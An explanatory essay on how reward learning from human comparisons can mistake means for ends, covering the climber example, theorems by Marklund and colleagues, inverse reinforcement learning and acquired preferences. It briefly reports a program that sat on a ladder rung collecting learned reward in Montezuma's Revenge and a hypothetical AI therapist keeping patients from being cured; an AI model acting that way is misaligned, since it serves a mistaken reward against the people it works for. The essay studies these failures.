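Suppose the assistant has learned everything correctly except that it gives climbing a reward of 5. It calculates that a full trip earns 105 in 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while staying on the slope earns 5 a day, so it keeps her on the slope forever. Her actual reward there is −1 a day, the lowest average any plan could give her.

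A mistaken reward of 5 may sound like a large error, but it takes very little conflation to produce one.

| | At home | Climbing | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value, compared with being at home | 0 | 97.06 | 99.03 |
| Learned reward if β is 0.06 | 0 | 4.88 | 99.94 |

Climbing leads straight to the summit, so it has almost the same value, and even a small share of that value outweighs the drawbacks of the climb. The formulas in the extended version of the paper, by Marklund and colleagues, imply that the assistant goes wrong here once β is slightly above 0.02.

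Their first theorem generalises this. However small the degree of conflation, a learner that maximises the learned reward will end up with −1 a day if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β². With β at 0.06, M would have to exceed 2,500, but the climber's case goes wrong at 100, so the proof's bound on M is stricter than necessary.

Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions from the example. The person's large rewards must be hard to revisit, and there must be a situation that can lead to large rewards, gives little itself and is easy to stay in or return to. If the climber could set out again after one day at home, a trip would take three days. The mistaken assistant would then expect 35 a day from repeated trips and only 5 a day from the slope, so it would send her to the summit.

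Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained a program on a reward function learned from people, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The top rung had a high learned reward that the program could keep collecting, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

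The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to put off washing their hands for a minute, and later for much longer. An AI that had learned to treat each short delay as a success might keep asking for one-minute delays, since a cured patient would stop coming.

### Why comparisons between clips produce the error

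A common way to teach an AI system what people want is to show people two short clips of its behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people add up the reward they see in each clip and tend to choose the clip with the higher total.

People also think about what will happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of someone who compares clips of chess games and cares only about winning. This person will often choose a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, even if neither clip shows the end of a game. The standard method can explain the choice only by assuming that capturing a queen is rewarding in itself.

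Marklund and Van Roy suggest that people score a clip in this way instead:

score = rewards during the clip + value of the situation at the end

Keramati and colleagues proposed much the same sum for people who plan a few steps ahead and use a cached value for the rest.

The second theorem of Marklund and colleagues describes what the standard method learns from people who judge clips like this. It assumes that each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting point, that the comparisons link all the situations, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. The learned reward then equals the value function, apart from a constant. Since both clips start in the same place, the person's choice depends only on the value of where each one ends, and the method records that value as reward. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

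The third theorem shows that, in the three-situation example, a learner trained on such comparisons ends up with −1 a day for any ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is above a threshold. With ε at 0.01, the threshold is only about 1.01. It would rise to just 2.33 if the climber had a 50% chance of setting out each day.

Some evidence suggests that people judging a clip do consider what might happen after it ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a self-driving car handling traffic well and others a car drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, always within the law. People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more. The effect was small, there were 46 people in each group, and neither group differed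 reliably from a third that saw no video beforehand. The analysis used only answers people gave with extreme confidence.

However, relying on expectations doesn't always do harm. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers people who judge clips by how far each decision falls short of the best one available. For the climber, going on to the summit is the best decision, so it falls short by 0, while staying on the slope falls short by about 1.97 a day. A learner that mistook these figures for rewards would score staying at about −1.97 a day and going on at 0, so it would send her to the summit. Knox and colleagues prove that this mistake doesn't change which plans are best if the learner's figures are exact. If the figures contain errors, those along some loop may add up to more than zero, and the learner can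 then keep raising its total by repeating the loop.

The harm therefore depends on how people compare clips. The standard method confuses means with ends if people mostly judge the situation at the end of a clip, but it has a better chance of working if they mostly judge the quality of the decisions. Knox and colleagues cite earlier work in which judgements of decisions fitted people's choices better than simple totals of reward did, but that does not settle how much weight people give to the situation at the end.

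Marklund and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They proved the first theorem only for their own example and have not yet found a version for more complicated environments. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict for real cases, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of true reward and value. Their therapist is hypothetical and their program only gets stuck on a ladder, so neither example shows harm to a real person.

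### Telling ends from means in what people choose

To avoid this mistake, Marklund and Van Roy have the learner estimate both a reward function and a value function from the same comparisons. They tested this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a small grid. One wrongly believed that a robot leaving one side of the grid would reappear on the opposite side, and so thought every corner was a good place to be. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same goal from both. When the clips showed only a few moves, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to recover the goal fairly accurately.

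Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the expected future was then the same for both and could not affect the choice. The equivalent for Alice would be to tell her that her health would be the same after either food, then ask her to choose between them. This question applies the dependence test, though she may not really believe what she is told about her health.

Another approach is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and designing the questions so that their answers fit the model the learner uses. In one experiment, researchers showed people each clip's total reward while they compared the clips. This can test whether people are able to judge this way, but outside an experiment nobody would know the totals in advance.

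A learner often sees only what people do. Economists and computer scientists have both tried to infer people's wants from their actions, but in both fields many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a problem described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026).

Suppose a man takes the number 7 bus to the swimming pool every Saturday. One explanation assigns the bus ride a reward of 0 and the swim a reward of 10. Another assigns the ride 4 and the swim 6, with a penalty of 4 for going home without swimming. Both total 10 for a normal trip and 0 for one without a swim, so they predict the same choices as long as the bus goes to the pool. The second explanation moves part of the reward from the end to the means. Researchers call this kind of shift potential shaping, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves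 that actions in a single unchanging environment cannot rule it out.

If the city reroutes the bus to a retail park, the first explanation predicts that the man will find another way to the pool, while the second predicts that he will also keep riding the number 7 if he has time for both. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove the ambiguity. Its learner first watches an expert in every available environment, then repeatedly chooses the environment expected to reduce its remaining uncertainty most. In the paper's tests, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

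Some changes are more informative than others. Repainting the bus, for example, would not help the learner work out why the man rides it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two environments, one of which leaves strictly more reward functions possible than the other, even with unlimited feedback.

This is the same logic as in the devaluation experiments, but Villin and colleagues make a stronger assumption about people, that an expert's wants stay the same across environments and that the expert adjusts to each one almost perfectly. They show that their results still hold approximately for a less capable expert, with an error that grows with the expert's mistakes. If the man boards the number 7 from habit on the first Saturday after the change, a learner that watched only that day would conclude that he likes the bus.

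People often work out one another's goals from far fewer observations. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a model that captures much of how they do this, in which goals are made up of sub-goals and relations between things. A learner that represented goals this way could record that the bus is a means to the swim, instead of giving the bus and the swim separate numbers.

### When the means has become an end

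All these methods assume that the learner has a true reward function to find, and Marklund and Van Roy adopt this as an axiom. The assumption is harder to apply if means can turn into ends. Suppose Alice started eating vegetables for her health, but after ten years she would eat them even if they had no health benefit. An assistant that treated eating vegetables as an end for her would no longer be obviously wrong.

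One answer is that the learner would be right, because Alice's true reward for vegetables used to be low and is now high, and how it changed does not matter. A remark by Marklund and colleagues supports this answer. They note that people seem to be born wanting food and play, although these contribute only indirectly to having descendants. In that sense evolution built means into human rewards, yet few people would say a child who plays for fun is making a mistake.

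On this view, the opposite error can be just as harmful. If the climber has come to enjoy climbing so much that its true reward is 5, an assistant that still puts it at −1 will keep sending her home to wait. She will get about 1.03 a day instead of 5, a loss of almost 4 a day, compared with a loss of about 2 from the original mistake.

But the same arithmetic implies that if she enjoyed climbing even slightly, with a reward of 1, she should stay on the slope forever and never reach another summit. Hardly any climber would want that. People get bored, but the model assigns the same reward to the thousandth day on the slope as to the first. She may also enjoy climbing only on the way to a summit, like the gambler who is thrilled by the lever because it might pay out. So the assistant could be right that she enjoys climbing and still make a terrible plan for her.

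The other answer is that treating an acquired want as an end can still be a mistake, because the want may be an estimate that the person would revise. For example, the woman who planned to become a manager was relying on an estimate from when she was in debt. An assistant that treated the job as her end might keep arranging courses and interviews for a job she would stop wanting after a week in it. On this view, the assistant should aim at what she would want once her estimates matched the facts.

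Shard theory makes that target less definite. If a person's values depend on which experiences they have and in what order, the same woman might settle into any of several sets of wants as she gains experience. The theory also challenges the axiom, because a child who wants juice more when it is in sight has no single reward for juice, and a learner would have to discover that seeing it makes a difference. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) lists this as an open difficulty, since people may divide up the world differently from the system learning about them.

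The first answer seems right for wants that would survive good information and long experience, and the second for wants that would not. Either way, the assistant has to find out how the want responds to change. It could offer Alice ice cream as healthy as vegetables. If she switches for good, the vegetables were probably a means. If she keeps choosing vegetables, she may like them, or she may doubt that the ice cream is as healthy.

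The assistant could also watch whether she keeps eating vegetables after her doctor says they make no difference to her health. If she stops that week, they were a means. If she continues, the assistant still has to rule out a habit or an old estimate, as with the retired teacher's free lessons, and that could take a year or more.

Unlike the artificial system Byrnes imagined, Alice has no record of where her preferences came from that the assistant could read. The assistant may also change her preferences while trying to measure them, because a year of well-cooked vegetables could teach her to like vegetables.

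Van Roy recommends that a learner keep learning what a person wants while it acts, and ask before doing anything that could turn out very badly. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and Van Roy suggests that the genie might have replied, "are you really sure? even food?" Midas could have answered at once, but Alice may find it harder to say whether she would still want vegetables if they did her no good, so the assistant may have to wait and see what she eats.
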